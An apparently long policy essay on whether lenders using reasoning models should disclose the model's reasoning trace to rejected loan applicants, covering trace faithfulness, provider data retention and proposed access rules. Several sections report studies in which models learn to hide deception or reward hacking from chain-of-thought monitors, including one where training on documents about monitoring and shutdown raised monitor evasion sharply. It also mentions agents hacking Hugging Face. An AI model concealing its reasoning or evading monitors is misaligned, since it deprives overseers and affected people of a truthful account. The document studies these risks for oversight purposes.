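Giving applicants a summary instead of the raw trace might not prevent disclosure from making the trace less faithful. If a separate model writes the summary and the provider trains only that model, the raw trace doesn't change. But if the provider penalises the reasoning model whenever a summary reveals something awkward, the reasoning model can learn to omit such information from the raw trace.

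### Models that have learned who reads their traces

A model might also write its reasoning differently when it has information about who will read it, but a sentence in the prompt seems to make little difference. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted misleading hints in questions for 11 models. When the prompt included a notice that the model's reasoning "is being monitored and logged", the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 20.7% to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

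In a smaller follow-up, Mehta varied the notice. Models mentioned the hint in 33.2% of responses with the ordinary notice, 30.5% when it warned that a safety researcher would review the reasoning, and 39.1% when it warned that somebody would flag hidden influences. These results don't suggest that models stop mentioning hints when the prompt mentions an auditor. But models might react differently to an opposing lawyer than to a safety researcher, and Mehta identified mentions by keyword search. Several of the models came from companies that withhold raw traces, so the results may reflect the text shown to users more than the reasoning behind it.

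Knowledge of monitoring gained in training can have a much larger effect. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels first trained eight models on documents that led them to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained one version of each model on more documents about the same behaviour, and another on documents describing a monitor that reads traces and a policy of shutting down any model it catches. Neither set contained example traces. In cases with a defect, the share of responses that were deceptive and escaped the monitor rose in all eight models. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9%.

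The monitor's detection rate fell by only 7.4% on a harder task, stealing login credentials, where the model had to work out a complete command. As in the experiments by Yong and colleagues, the trace stayed more informative when the model had to use it to do the task.

This experiment is the most worrying for a disclosure rule because the rule would be public. Court opinions, news reports and law firms' advice about traces would be on the internet, where developers collect training text. A protective order could keep the applicant's trace confidential, but future models could still learn from this public text that courts read traces.

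There are good reasons not to treat 50.9% as a forecast, though. The researchers gave their models a far higher concentration of documents about monitoring than ordinary training text would contain, and they used a fairly simple monitor. They also can't tell whether the models reasoned about the monitor or merely learned to avoid a topic. They present the result as showing that this can happen, not that it is likely in today's models.

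A reader who commented on their post suggested a less sinister explanation. The models had been told not to reveal internal information to outsiders, and may have applied that instruction to the trace once they learned from the documents that someone else was reading it. This could easily happen in lending, where a model told to keep the lender's policy confidential might leave the policy out of any trace it treats as public. The applicant would then lose that evidence even though nobody had tried to deceive her.

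### Instructions from the lender

Although the lender doesn't train the model, it writes the prompt and could use it to tell the model to discuss only debts and income in its reasoning.

Most models probably wouldn't be very good at altering their traces for disclosure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task came with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Telling them that somebody was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. Larger models complied somewhat more often, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance.

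GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, succeeded in controlling only 0.3% of its reasoning traces that were 10,000 characters long. Shorter traces are easier to control, and the trace for a loan decision might be much shorter. OpenAI acknowledges that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for the ability that matters, and that it doesn't know whether models will remain this bad at controlling their traces.

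How the provider trained the model makes a big difference. When Yong and colleagues told the original gpt-oss-20b to hide its side task, its monitorability changed relatively little. After the training on rewritten traces, the same kind of instruction cut the average score from 0.68 to 0.22. A lender using the trained model could probably get the defensible wording it asked for. A lender could probably get the same result by downloading an open-weight model and retraining it, and rules for providers might not cover that lender.

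A lender that told its model never to mention neighbourhoods in its trace would be creating evidence. The applicant would ask for the prompt as well as the trace, and a jury would think worse of that instruction than of most things the trace could contain. Vaguer instructions, such as to keep the reasoning professional and avoid sensitive subjects, would be harder to use against the lender.

Prompts can also make traces more informative. Yong and colleagues asked their retrained model to state any hidden task or outside influence. This brought monitorability back to about the original model's level on a set of science questions, and higher on another test. Their score penalizes false alarms, so the model can't have achieved this just by reporting a hidden task or influence every time.

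Mehta's results are a reason for caution about such prompts. When the prompt told models to check for hints and report them, they mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment. But in a separate test with no hints, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting one. Under the earlier assumption that a factor drives 10% of refusals, those rates would make a mention nearly worthless:

$P(D \mid M) = \dfrac{1 \times 0.10}{1 \times 0.10 + 0.682 \times 0.90} \approx 14\%$

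The true rate of false reports may be much lower than the measured rate. Mehta's software looked for words such as "hint", so a response stating that the question contained no hint could have counted as reporting one. Even so, a court shouldn't assume that a trace is better evidence because the lender's prompt asked for openness. An expert would have to measure how often the same prompt produces false reports.

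### Shorter, missing and unreadable traces

Providers pay for every token a model generates, so they have reason to shorten traces whether or not courts can demand them. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers with less reasoning, which cut the average trace on a set of difficult science questions from about 71 sentences to 24. Another model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on the science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader set of questions.

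Those losses are small for such a large cut. But the ratings measure whether a reader could follow the reasoning to the answer, not whether the shorter traces left out passing remarks, and the applicant hopes to find one about her neighbourhood.

Deleting traces would defeat disclosure much more completely than making them less faithful, and its effect is clear without an experiment. A duty to keep traces for a fixed period would prevent this without affecting how the model writes.

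Providers could also stop generating readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues discuss experimental models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words and might not need to write anything down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers might have to train another model to translate such reasoning into text. A court would then have no readable original to check the translation against. Ordinary models may also need their traces less over time. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks models can do without written reasoning has roughly doubled every year.

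Providers could have made all of these changes because they wanted better or cheaper models. Fear of disclosure might affect a close decision, but a provider is unlikely to redesign its main product because some borrowers' lawyers read traces.

Traces can also become hard to read when developers leave them alone. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, whose developers trained them to reason by rewarding outcomes, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their traces before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were noticeably easier to read. Some pressure on traces may therefore make them more useful to a court.

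### The comparison with human officials

The usual reason for letting agencies keep internal deliberations private is that officials give franker advice when they don't expect outsiders to read it. An official who expects a memo to appear in the newspaper may leave out the doubts and bad ideas that make it useful, or not write it. Providers could make a similar argument for keeping reasoning traces private.

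The comparison with officials fits the provider's staff better than it fits the model. An official who hears that a court has published a colleague's memo can start writing differently the next day, but a model's weights don't change when a judge reads one of its traces. For the model to write differently, someone has to retrain it, change its prompt or give it new text to learn from. The people who decide on those changes worry about lawsuits and headlines much as officials do. But they also leave emails, training records and earlier versions of the model that an investigator can examine, which makes their decisions much easier to prove than an official's choice to leave a thought out of a memo.

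Officials also have a personal interest in privacy, since a published remark can end a career. A model has no comparable interest for a court to protect, so the argument for protecting traces has to be that confidentiality keeps them informative. A court can ask for evidence of that.

### Disclosure after a dispute, and a ban on training

None of these experiments put a company or a model under a legal duty to disclose. They mostly used deliberate training, test prompts or artificial documents, so applying their results to lawsuits takes some judgment about incentives.

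Showing every trace to every user would put more pressure on providers than giving a few traces to experts under a protective order. Users would complain about ugly reasoning, journalists would quote it, and raters' reactions to it could influence training. Confidential disclosure avoids most of this, but providers would still fear losing a lawsuit, and one expensive verdict could worry them more than many complaints. However, a person who sues over a loan will usually sue the lender, and a provider that isn't liable has less reason to retrain its model.

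Lawmakers could try to protect traces by forbidding providers to reward or penalise models for what their traces contain. This would address Korbak and colleagues' main worry, but it would not stop the spillover from training on answers, the effect of public documents about monitoring, or instructions in a lender's prompt. A ban worded to cover only rewards would also miss the method Yong and colleagues used, which relied on rewritten examples instead.

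A ban that was too broad would rule out repairs. Anwar and colleagues improved damaged traces by training on them. With n traces for the same prompt, the reward for trace $z_i$ and its answer $y_i$, which is $|y_i|$ tokens long, was

$r_i = \dfrac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log P(y_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$

The reward is high when the answer is more probable after its own trace than after the other traces. A loan trace that consisted only of "I should consider this file carefully" would earn a low reward, because it fits both an approval and a refusal. The reward doesn't refer to any monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. The researchers also limited how far the training could change the answer that follows a given trace.

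In the programming experiment, the monitor caught 37.4% of cheating attempts, up from 1.4%, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%, and cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. The same method worked well on a model that the researchers had trained with Haskins and colleagues' recipe, where the share of deceptive responses the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The damage is therefore at least partly reversible, although Anwar and colleagues don't know how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

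A ban would also need inspections, since OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on traces by accident. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the reward system saw would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8% error. If each sample had an 8% chance of revealing the error, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. Inspectors could also alter only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

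A regulator could check whether a disclosure rule had made traces less faithful by comparing traces with reruns. Suppose that before the rule, changing the address alters the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, and 25% of the refusals caused by the address have traces that mention the neighbourhood. If the mentions then fell to 5% while the 30-point gap remained, somebody would have changed the traces without fixing the decisions. If the gap closed as well, the mentions would have fallen because the model had stopped using the address.

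## What providers keep and what outside evaluators have seen

A regulator can compare old traces with new ones only if somebody kept the old ones. The loan applicant likewise needs somebody to have kept the trace from her own case, but companies that sell access to their models usually delete customers' text within weeks, and she may not see a lawyer for months.

### What reaches the lender

Google follows the same practice as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its developer guide *Gemini thinking* (June 2026), Google returns an encrypted signature for each reasoning step, plus a summary if the customer has turned summaries on. It charges for the full reasoning but never returns it. Summaries arrive only with the response, so a lender that set up its system without disputes in mind probably has none.

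There may also be no trace. By default, current Claude models can skip reasoning on a simple request, and a routine loan file might count as one. If the lender says it has no trace, the applicant's lawyer should ask for the number of reasoning tokens, which Google and OpenAI report with each response. A count above zero would mean that someone either deleted the trace or still has it in a form the lender can't read.

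The encrypted copy is hard to use outside the lender's own account. Several of the newest Claude models accept a reasoning block only from the account that produced it or a linked one. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning if it comes from another organisation or if the customer has switched to a different family of models, and describes these checks as safeguards against distillation. The applicant's expert therefore couldn't load the lender's copy into a separate account and question the model about it. The lender could ask the model to write out its hidden reasoning, but several Claude models may refuse such requests.

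These restrictions also prevent the expert from deleting "the neighbourhood is risky" from the trace and rerunning the model from that point. Customers have to return Claude's reasoning blocks unmodified, so the provider would have to run that test itself. The expert could still rerun the whole file with another address. But the newest Claude models don't allow changes to the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, so the expert couldn't reduce the randomness and would need many runs.

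Providers are technically able to return the raw trace, and withholding it is a business decision. In October 2025, Anthropic returned the full text for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and told customers who needed it for Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. Its November 2026 documentation doesn't include that offer. A large bank might still be able to negotiate for raw traces, but a small lender probably couldn't.

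### How long the provider keeps it

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and stores responses from its main interface for at least 30 days. The logs may contain customer content "such as prompts and responses", but it is unclear from this description whether they include raw traces. The stored responses probably include traces in some form, because the model can draw on its earlier reasoning when a customer continues from a stored response.

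If the lender instead uses OpenAI's feature for saving whole conversations, OpenAI keeps them until the lender deletes them. An engineer probably chose between these features for convenience, but the choice could determine whether the trace still exists six months later.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes the default as automatic deletion within 30 days. Under either description, the lender shouldn't count on Anthropic still having the data after a month.

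The exception covers models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days because some misuse can be seen only across many requests. Anthropic may also keep text for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. An applicant whose file happened to trigger a safety filter could therefore have better evidence for a dispute than other applicants.

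Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Customers also get their own logs, which are kept for up to 55 days by default, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. They can shorten this to as little as seven days, or save chosen logs to a dataset with no set expiry date. The logs cover the request through to the response, so they probably contain at most a summary and the encrypted signature, not the raw trace.

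These periods are short for a credit dispute. Suppose the lender runs the model on the day it receives the completed application and sends the notice 30 days later, as Regulation B allows. A provider that deletes traces after 30 days may have deleted the applicant's trace before she reads the notice. With a 55-day period, she would have a little over three weeks to find a lawyer and ask the provider in writing to keep the trace.

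### What the lender could produce after six months

OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to the reasoning text, as a user on the company's developer forum noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. The table compares running gpt-oss on the lender's own machines with using the hosted models, assuming that nobody asked for the records to be kept longer and no safety system flagged them.

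| Arrangement | Date of documentation | What the lender receives besides the answer | How long the provider keeps it | What the lender could produce after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default storage | Autumn 2026 | Summary on request | At least 30 days | The summary, if it requested and saved one |
| OpenAI, saved conversation | Autumn 2026 | Summary on request | Until the lender deletes it | The summary, and OpenAI probably still has the trace |
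| OpenAI, zero retention | Autumn 2026 | Encrypted copy, summary on request | Not kept after processing | The encrypted copy and any summary, if saved |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Encrypted copy, summary on request | At least 30 days, then deleted | The encrypted copy and any summary, if saved |
| Anthropic, most other current models | November 2026 | Encrypted copy, summary on request | No more than 30 days | The encrypted copy and any summary, if saved |
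| Google, Gemini | June 2026 (display), autumn 2026 (storage) | Encrypted signature, summary on request | 55 days | The signature and any summary, if saved |
| gpt-oss on the lender's own machines | Undated | Raw trace | The provider never has it | The raw trace, if saved |

Only the last arrangement leaves the lender with a raw trace it can read and export. In most of the others, its best evidence would be an encrypted copy that the provider might still be able to decrypt.

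The lender could end up with less evidence under OpenAI's default storage than under its zero-retention option. With zero retention, each response includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the lender can keep for years. OpenAI doesn't send that copy automatically under default storage because it stores the response itself, and it promises to keep the response for only 30 days.

A lender could also easily throw its encrypted copy away. Claude customers need to send reasoning blocks back only when the model is using tools, such as a search engine or a database. A lender that sends one file and gets one recommendation has no operational reason to save the block, and its system may record only the answer.

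Lenders should check what their logs contain before describing them to a court. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in the session logs on his own computer and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

### Competition to keep less

Providers now compete over how little customer data they keep. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised eligible customers that it would not retain their prompts or responses after processing them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

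Customers have good reason to want their data deleted, since a loan file contains a person's income, debts and address, and a provider can't leak data it has deleted. But deletion also removes the provider's copy of the applicant's trace, which may be the only readable one. If the lender has also discarded the encrypted copy, there is no trace left to disclose, even under a protective order.

Both companies are also developing ways to monitor misuse while giving customers more control over the data. OpenAI's system sends the company a narrow safety signal, and customers who combine it with zero retention must set up storage that they control. Anthropic planned to offer a similar option from autumn 2026, with the monitoring data kept in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. If the stored data included traces, the lender would find it harder to argue that the traces were outside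 its control, though it might still be unable to read them.

A cloud provider may hold the relevant data instead of the company that developed the model. When a customer uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the data that the 30-day rule covers stays in that cloud provider's environment. The applicant's lawyer should find out which platform the lender used before preparing a subpoena.

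### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders have already read a large number of raw traces from a closed model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three people investigate at its offices: two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

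The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited them back once to clarify how it had compiled the datasets, and again to provide a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. An expert who receives traces from a lender should ask how they were selected, since even a cooperative company's first set can be incomplete.

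The investigators would each have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day to cover everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". An expert with thousands of loan traces might have to do the same and would then need to check a sample by hand. The applicant's own trace, though, is short enough for a person to read.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from raw traces. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

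This arrangement weakens the claim that raw traces are too sensitive for any outsider to read. A provider that let three people study 1,300 of them would struggle to explain why one expert couldn't read a single loan trace under similar conditions. It could reply that it chose and trusted these investigators, whereas the applicant would choose her own expert. A protective order can partly address that objection by letting the provider challenge an expert who works for a competitor.

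A court shouldn't copy the redaction terms, though, because OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and also decided what the report could quote. In a lawsuit, the expert must be able to quote the relevant passages to the court, under seal if necessary, and the judge should settle disputes over what stays secret.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. An expert hired by the applicant would have different incentives, which the lender's lawyers would quickly point out.

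METR has since called for independent investigations that would go further, The Decoder reports. Investigators would examine how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident and whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Most applicants wouldn't need such an investigation. To contest a refusal, it is usually enough to show that the model counted, for example, certain neighbourhoods against applicants. An applicant who wanted to know why the model had learned to do this would need similar access to its training.

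### What Anthropic showed and what it redacted

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt more with internal documents and data than with individual traces. In one, METR (2026) examined the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, and METR also reviewed the redactions in the public version.

Another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, relied substantially on evidence that the company hadn't published, including an internal survey of how its staff used models. METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, but readers can't examine that evidence and have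 to take those conclusions partly on trust.

That may be acceptable in a report to the public, which otherwise might learn nothing, but it would work badly in the loan dispute. If the applicant's expert concluded from a secret trace that her neighbourhood had counted against her, the lender would rightly object that it couldn't test the conclusion. She would have the same objection if the lender's expert cleared the model. Both sides' lawyers and experts need to see the passages, even if nobody else does.

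### Auditors on the way

More outsiders will soon examine these companies. In December 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

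These audits concern the safety of the developers' models, not decisions about individual people. An auditor might read some traces to check whether a company's monitoring works, but would have little reason to choose traces from one lender's refusals. An audit could still help the applicant's expert decide what to ask for and how far to trust it, if it established how long the provider keeps traces or whether graders had seen them during training. The applicant could use those findings only if the auditor published them or a court ordered their disclosure.

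## Proposed rules for access, compared on one case

What the loan applicant can get today depends on where she lives, whether she sues and what somebody happened to save. A general rule could settle this before any dispute. The five serious candidates range from giving her the raw trace on request to giving nobody access. We first assume that the provider still has a readable copy of the trace.

### The raw trace on request

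The most open rule would entitle every rejected applicant to the raw trace, without a lawsuit or a stated reason. People need to see a mistake to correct it, and a 2021 law article quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* extends this to "incorrect data, reasoning, or inferences". Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty on data protection, includes a right to "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when someone applies the results to you. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that this right, unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, also covers partly automated decisions. But the treaty predates reasoning models, so its "reasoning" need not mean a trace.

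Under this rule the applicant could get her trace within days. If the model had misread her income, she might notice sooner than an expert would, because she knows what she earns. She also wouldn't have to explain why she needed the trace before seeing it, as Martell Chubbs had to do with the code in his case.

Reading the rest would be harder. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in traces complained that long ones were repetitive and badly organised. They also struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction.

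Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want to discourage people from asking models for user-facing reasons at all. A trace reads like a person thinking, which makes the system look capable of judgement. If people also believe that the system knows more than they do, they may accept its conclusion instead of weighing the evidence. Their argument covers AI systems in general, with medicine as an example, and they don't claim that traces always have this effect.

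I think their objection applies more to the loan officer than to the applicant, who already rejects the decision. But the applicant could still misread the trace. She might take a passing remark about her neighbourhood as proof of wrongdoing and pay for a hopeless lawsuit, or find no such remark and drop a good claim.

This rule would expose the provider to distillation more than any other rule would. It would also create the strongest training pressure, since a newspaper could publish any trace.

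### Different access for different users

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose giving different types of user different access. Academic researchers would get raw traces, with personal details removed and redistribution forbidden. Businesses would buy restricted access under licences, backed by audits, watermarks that help trace leaks, and fines of up to twice the licence fee. The general public would get a short step-by-step account in plain language, below a bold warning that the model can be wrong and that they must not rely on its reasoning in matters such as law or investment until a qualified person has checked it.

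This plan would give raw traces to the people best able to study them and spare everyone else pages of false starts. University researchers could use the traces to look for discrimination across many lenders. But Chen and colleagues also want academics to use them to develop small models, which is close to what providers fear.

The applicant doesn't fit any of these tiers because she never used the model. The lender used it, and the plan doesn't require the lender to pass anything on to her. Even if she counted as a member of the public, she would get an edited account, because developers would have to prune repetition and "flag ambiguous or biased logic for revision". Those edits would improve a consumer product, but they could remove the biased passage she needs as evidence. Regular clarity audits and a complaint button would also give developers a steady reason to train the model to write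 more presentable traces.

A fourth tier could fix this. A rejected applicant would get the summary at once and, if she disputed the decision, her expert would get the raw trace. The penalties would also need to change, because they are set at twice the licence fee and she pays no fee.

### An expert under a protective order

American courts can already let an expert read the trace under a protective order, but applicants can't count on it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Sarah Cen, Hannah Ismael and Lucia Zheng, lists 24 proceedings in which a party sought TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The paper proposes a three-part test to make such rulings more consistent.

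The judge first compares what each side has, including the model, data, logs, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the applicant can already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has. She has only a notice, while the lender and provider together have her file, the prompt, the model and the trace, so her request would probably pass this step.

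The judge then works out the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim. For a case about biased hiring software, Cen and colleagues suggest the ability to query the system, the employer's prompt and perhaps a sample of applications. For the loan, it would be reruns of her file with the lender's prompt. She may ask for the trace instead if

$\dfrac{\text{benefit of the trace to her}}{\text{risk to the other side}} \ge \dfrac{\text{benefit of reruns to her}}{\text{risk to the other side}}$

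Showing one trace to one expert carries little risk. The benefit is harder to measure, because Cen and colleagues define it as what she would have to spend to get equivalent access herself, and no amount of money would recreate the original trace. The formula would help a judge more as a reminder to compare the trace with reruns than as a calculation.

Finally, the lender or provider may offer a substitute for the trace that serves her purpose equally well. If it values secrecy more than winning, it can withhold the trace and accept an adverse inference, meaning the court may assume the trace would have hurt its case.

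A lender might try to avoid all this by arguing that its loan officer made the decision. That argument worked for the Canadian government in *Mehrara v. Canada*, which Cen and colleagues describe. Immigration officers used a program called Chinook to view applications, and the government presented it as only a display tool. Officials had been deleting the program's spreadsheets every day, and the court found the officers' working notes and a risk indicator irrelevant.

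The applicant would learn about the passages her expert could use in court, and the provider would risk little if everyone obeyed the order. She would need a lawyer and an expert, which may cost more than the loan is worth to her. Reading time is a small part of that cost, since one loan trace might take an hour. By comparison, The New York Times estimated that reviewing about 80,000 entries from its own AI tools would take over 1,300 hours, or about a minute each. The judge found the request for those entries irrelevant and disproportionate, according to K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026).

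Her expert should keep the results on a machine the other side doesn't control. In the same litigation, news organisations searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. They lost the programs and search results stored on one of those computers, and each side blamed the other.

### Samples for auditors and a tested explanation for the applicant

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue for giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces. They write for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and want developers to report five things about each model:

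- whether outsiders can see its raw traces and the relevant details of its architecture
- how readable the traces are
- how faithful they are
- how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much traces improve monitoring

Access matters most because outsiders can't check the other figures without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reported only some of the five figures.

Davies and Bearman are worried about dangerous AI behaviour, but a lending regulator could use similar access. Its auditors would read a random sample of each lender's traces. In the earlier example, 25 of 1,000 refusals had traces that correctly gave the neighbourhood as a reason. A sample of 100 would have about a 92% chance ($1 - 0.975^{100}$) of including at least one. One such trace would be enough to justify a closer look, but far too little evidence to measure how often the lender discriminates.

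*TRUST* (2025) describes splitting traces into segments that software, language models and people check separately. It also mixes traces from several providers so that auditors don't know whose they are judging. Hiding the source prevents favouritism, but a fair-lending auditor must eventually learn which lender wrote the prompt. Splitting a trace could also separate a remark about the neighbourhood from the conclusion it led to.

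The applicant would receive a tested explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) offers a suitable standard, though it mainly concerns models that account for human choices. Under that standard, an account counts as an explanation only after a test that can distinguish it from other plausible accounts. If the lender attributed the rejection to her debts, it would have to show that lower debts usually lead to approval and that a different address makes no difference.

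She would have to trust whoever ran the test and would never see any passage that might have given her a better argument. But this rule would help people who can't afford to sue, and would depend less on any single trace.

Reruns may become more important, and auditors might have to rely mainly on them for models like GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed that this model, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without a reasoning trace. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released it anyway, which suggests that reputation alone may not protect traces.

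### Reasons and reruns without the trace

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that how someone reaches a decision is separate from how they justify it, which would support leaving traces out altogether. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, which they can challenge on appeal, but not to describe her neurons firing or her mind wandering. Górski thinks a bank owes its customers the same kind of justification, and that formulas and weights are no substitute.

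EU law gives this some support. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. Górski concludes that this provision displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. If so, the Viennese applicant could use the directive where the GDPR didn't help her, without waiting for the AI Act's postponed rules. The directive also limits credit assessments to relevant financial information, so a lender could hardly cite her neighbourhood as a justification.

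That is also the weakness of relying on justifications. A lender can write an excellent justification based on her debts even when her address caused the refusal. The cause matters under discrimination law, so this rule also needs a right to reruns. With both, she would learn the official reasons and whether her address affects the model's decisions, but not what happened in the original run.

### A refusal worked out from written rules

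A lender could make its stated reasons the actual causes of a decision by deriving the decision from them. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that does this when matching patients to clinical trials. It could work for loans as follows.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 38% of income unless she has held her job for six years, and refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. A language model first translates this policy into logic. With r for the ratio of debts to income, j for years in the job and b for a recent bankruptcy, the condition for approval is

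$(r \le 0.38 \ \text{or}\ j \ge 6)\ \text{and not}\ b$

The model then looks for each value in the applicant's file and records where it found it. Suppose her ratio is 41%, she has held her job for four years, and the file doesn't mention bankruptcy. The lender's policy for missing records is to assume no bankruptcy, so VERDICT enters that value and marks it as an assumption.

From here on, solvers make the decisions, not the language model. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The first one finds that her values don't satisfy the condition, so the result is a refusal. A second solver searches for the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. Either lowering her ratio to 38% or spending two more years in her job would be enough, and the solver picks one. The language model then puts the refusal, the assumption and the change into plain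 words.

Within the formal rules, making the change always reverses the decision. For language models that decided and gave reasons directly, editing patients' records to remove the stated obstacles changed the decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician judged about 80% of the edits valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the failures. VERDICT was at least as accurate as the alternatives, and mistakes in translating text into logic affected only 10 of 363 decisions in one test.

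A loan policy may be harder to write down. If the lender bought a reasoning model to weigh factors its rules don't cover, VERDICT would take away much of what the lender paid for. The applicant's address could also influence the translation, for instance when the model decides whether her job history counts as "stable". But she could see the value the model chose and dispute it.

Three other designs keep a record of the decision without relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires an AI agent to submit specific claims before it acts, such as which record it will change and under which rule. A server compares these claims with facts it holds separately, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The record excludes raw traces, partly because they can contain private data. In lending, the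 server could recalculate the applicant's debt ratio and stop a refusal based on a misread income. It would miss a refusal caused by her address if every claim about her debts was true.

In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard record with fields for the claim, the evidence, the objections and what is missing. Their main rule forbids any lasting change without a record, so a refusal couldn't take effect until the lender had one. They haven't yet tested whether this improves decisions.

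*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions a record should answer, including who decided, under which rule, what the result depends on and where to challenge it. Software can check that the answers aren't blank, but a false record passes every check. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. Replacing traces with written justifications could therefore shift the pressure to produce records that look good from the model to the staff.

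### The five rules side by side

No legislature has tried these rules on reasoning traces, so the entries on risk, pressure and cost are estimates.

| | Raw trace on request | Tiered access | Expert under protective order | Audits and tested explanation | Reasons and reruns, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant learns | Everything the model wrote | An edited account, if a tier covers her | The passages her expert can use | Tested reasons, and any pattern the auditor publishes | Official reasons, and the effect of changing her file |
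| What the provider risks | Publication and distillation | Leaks by licensed users | Little, if everyone obeys the order | Little, if auditors protect the samples | Almost nothing |
| Training pressure | Strongest | Strong, especially on what users see | Moderate, from fear of losing in court | Moderate, from published scores | Little on traces, more on staff |
| Cost | Low, apart from redaction | High, for licences and audits | High for the applicant | High to set up, low per applicant | Moderate, or high if the lender must formalise its policy |
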